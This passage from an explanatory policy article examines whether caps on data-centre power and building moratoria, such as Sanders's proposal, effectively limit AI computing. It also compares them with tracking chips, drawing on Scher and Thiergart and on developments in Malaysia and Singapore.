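Under a federal moratorium, companies could no longer avoid limits by building in another state, but they could still build abroad. Sanders tries to prevent this by restricting exports of computing hardware to countries without comparable AI laws, so his limit on buildings depends on a control on hardware.

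### How much computing a megawatt allows

Even if a government managed to cap the total power of its data centres and nobody moved abroad, computing would still grow as chips became more efficient.

Suppose the performance of leading AI systems grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and their power demand by a factor of 2.0. Performance per watt then grows by a factor of 1.25 a year (2.5 ÷ 2.0). Under a fixed cap on power, an owner who always had the newest chips could do 1.25 times as much computing each year as the year before, and about 2.4 times as much after four years (1.25⁴).

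Few owners replace all their chips every year. If an owner started with new chips and replaced a quarter of them each year, its computing would grow about 1.8 times over four years.

| After four years | Power | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 16 times | 39 times |
| Fixed power, all chips of the newest type | No change | 2.4 times |
| Fixed power, a quarter of chips replaced each year | No change | 1.8 times |

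The table supports both sides of the argument. Computing can still grow under a cap on power, but the country would have only about a sixteenth of the computing it would otherwise have. That limit is severe if the government can enforce it and companies cannot build elsewhere.

The result depends heavily on the yearly rate of improvement, because even small differences compound. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chip performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a site with the newest chips would do about 6.6 times as much computing after four years on the same power. The lower figure of 1.25 describes whole systems under the assumptions above.

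Better software adds to this. Scher and Thiergart also cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, so a run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. If that continued for four years, one chip-hour would achieve what took 81 at the start. A capped country could then train models as capable as today's with far less computing. It would still fall behind in training the best models, because rivals with more computing could use the same software.

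AI could also take a larger share of the power the cap allowed. If its share of data-centre electricity grows from a quarter to half while the total stays the same, its power use doubles. Ordinary electricity and water rules don't prevent this, and an AI company that badly wants a grid connection can often outbid a company that stores photographs.

A moratorium on new buildings limits computing even less than a cap does. Owners of existing sites can still fill unused capacity and, as the PUE example showed, use the power they save on cooling for more computing. Sanders's bill would be stricter than most because it also covers upgrades, which might include replacing old accelerators with new ones. A developer could also spread a large job over small sites. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, so 20 sites of that size could hold 100,000 H100s while each stayed below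 20 MW.

### Whether less computing means safer AI

Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the campaign group Public Knowledge, shares many of Sanders's worries about AI but thinks he has chosen the wrong tool. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, she describes the moratorium as "regulating buildings, in order to constrain compute, in order to pause capabilities". She contrasts data centres with nuclear weapons programmes, which countries can control fairly well because they depend on rare materials. A data centre needs land, electricity, cooling, fibre and chips, and only advanced chips are hard to find elsewhere. She cites Singapore as evidence that building would continue in other countries, with weaker environmental standards and less American influence.

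She also objects to the conditions for ending the pause, which include government review of AI products before release, but also union labour, local vetoes over data centres, an end to subsidies and protection against higher electricity bills. She thinks that trying to solve all of these at once makes Congress less likely to solve any of them. She would have Congress tighten chip export controls, protect whistleblowers and fund an AI safety institute with power to evaluate the most advanced models. She also fears that a moratorium led by the left could turn AI safety into a partisan cause.

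A reader commented below the article that such a bill can be useful even if it never passes, because people who worry about water or jobs might listen to warnings about advanced AI from a senator who also takes their concerns seriously. The reader compared this with the campaign to build more housing, in which developers, young renters and some socialists work together despite disliking one another's politics. Purser had asked what Congress would do with the time, and another commenter replied that it could pass the protections she proposes.

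The coalition argument is partly reasonable, since campaigns often need allies with different motives, and opposition to data centres has already brought moratoria into many town halls. But a resident who opposes a campus because of electricity bills may be satisfied once the developer agrees to pay for the substation, and then has no reason to keep fighting for tests of AI models. New York's pause, which exempts an AI supercomputer, followed this pattern.

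Governments in Asia have gone further and used scarcity to favour AI. Singapore's second round rewarded proposals that would host advanced computing for AI, according to Singapore Economic Development Board's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected* (2026). In February 2026 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said his government had been turning away data centres unrelated to AI for about two years, according to CNA's *Malaysia’s curb on non-AI data centres seen as ‘strategic throttle’* (2026). He did not say how officials decided which data centres were related to AI. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, warned that if a few GPUs or a dense rack were enough to qualify, every operator would claim to run an AI data centre. A country short of power may reasonably want to use it for the most valuable work, which many governments believe is AI.

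A delay helps only if somebody makes use of the time. In a year, Congress could set up an institute able to test models, or it could pass no new law. Algorithms would keep improving in the meantime, so laboratories would probably be able to do more with the same computing power by the end of the delay. Slowing AI development also does not necessarily make it safer. A developer short of computing power has to choose between training a new model, serving customers and running safety tests, and a limit on power use gives it no reason to protect the tests.

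### Records that power rules leave behind

Resource rules might help to govern AI in a more modest way, by producing records of data centres. To apply the rules, officials collect each site's location, owner, contracted power and actual power use. A regulator who later had to enforce an AI law would already know where the sites were.

Malaysia plans to write its new duty to disclose power use and GPU imports into law. Johari said the government needed to know who was behind each site and where it was, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). His concern was with the chips, and he said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and then exported them again.

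Electricity records can help to show when a data centre isn't using the chips its operator declared. Scher and Thiergart's figures imply 1.2 kW per H100, so a hall with 25,000 declared H100s should draw about 30 MW when they are all busy. If its meter shows 8 MW for several months, most of the chips are idle, still in boxes or gone, and an inspector has a good reason to visit.

Power use alone does not show which machines a data hall contains. The technology site Tom's Hardware noted that the minister also did not say whether operators would have to give models and serial numbers, which officials would need to tell one chip from another.

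Malaysia's records will have gaps. In November the trade ministry still lacked details of the data centres' customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Operators had not previously had to disclose these details and were often bound by confidentiality agreements. A separate bill on data centres should reach parliament in 2027. Until then, officials can list the sites reasonably well but know much less about who uses them.

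### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that countries verifying an AI treaty should track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding data centres. Their main reason is that a government could hide a dangerous site. A cluster of 5,000 H100s uses about as much electricity as 5,500 US homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 MW, so neither the power demand nor the building would stand out. A law opening every site above 5 MW to inspectors would cover hundreds or thousands of sites, including some that run classified government networks. Since most data-centre electricity goes to work other than AI, most visits would find nothing relevant.

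Chips are also easier to track from the start, because fewer than 20 fabrication plants make the advanced ones. Inspectors who entered a data centre would spend their time finding out which chips it held, which a record of the chips would already show.

Events in Malaysia support the claim that chip rules reach AI more directly. After the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips and rented computing in November, a banker in Kuala Lumpur told The Straits Times that his institution had put new data-centre deals on hold. A former manager of a project there predicted that up to half of the capacity signed for in South-east Asia might never be built. An official in Johor expected no widespread cancellations, and it is too early to know who is right.

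The American rule also distinguishes between sites that an electricity limit would treat alike. According to a source familiar with the operator DayOne, TikTok accounts for less than 40% of DayOne's 2,300 MW of customer orders and uses the space for ordinary processors. The rule does not restrict those halls, but a cap on Johor's electricity would count their power use the same as that of a hall of Nvidia's newest racks.

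Tracking chips has its own weaknesses. Governments would have to find the millions of accelerators that companies have already bought and resold, and Scher and Thiergart admit that the definition of an AI chip has changed before and may change again. If people learned to pool gaming GPUs for large training runs, a register of data-centre chips would not include them. Counting chips also does not show what they are used for.

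Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend monitoring both data centres and chips, though they concede that monitoring data centres alone may be enough for domestic regulation. For a national regulator, building records identify a site's address and responsible owner, and chip records show whether the site matters for AI. Malaysia's plan would collect both kinds of record, but chip records only for GPUs under American export controls, so a hall full of older or weaker accelerators would appear only as electricity use.
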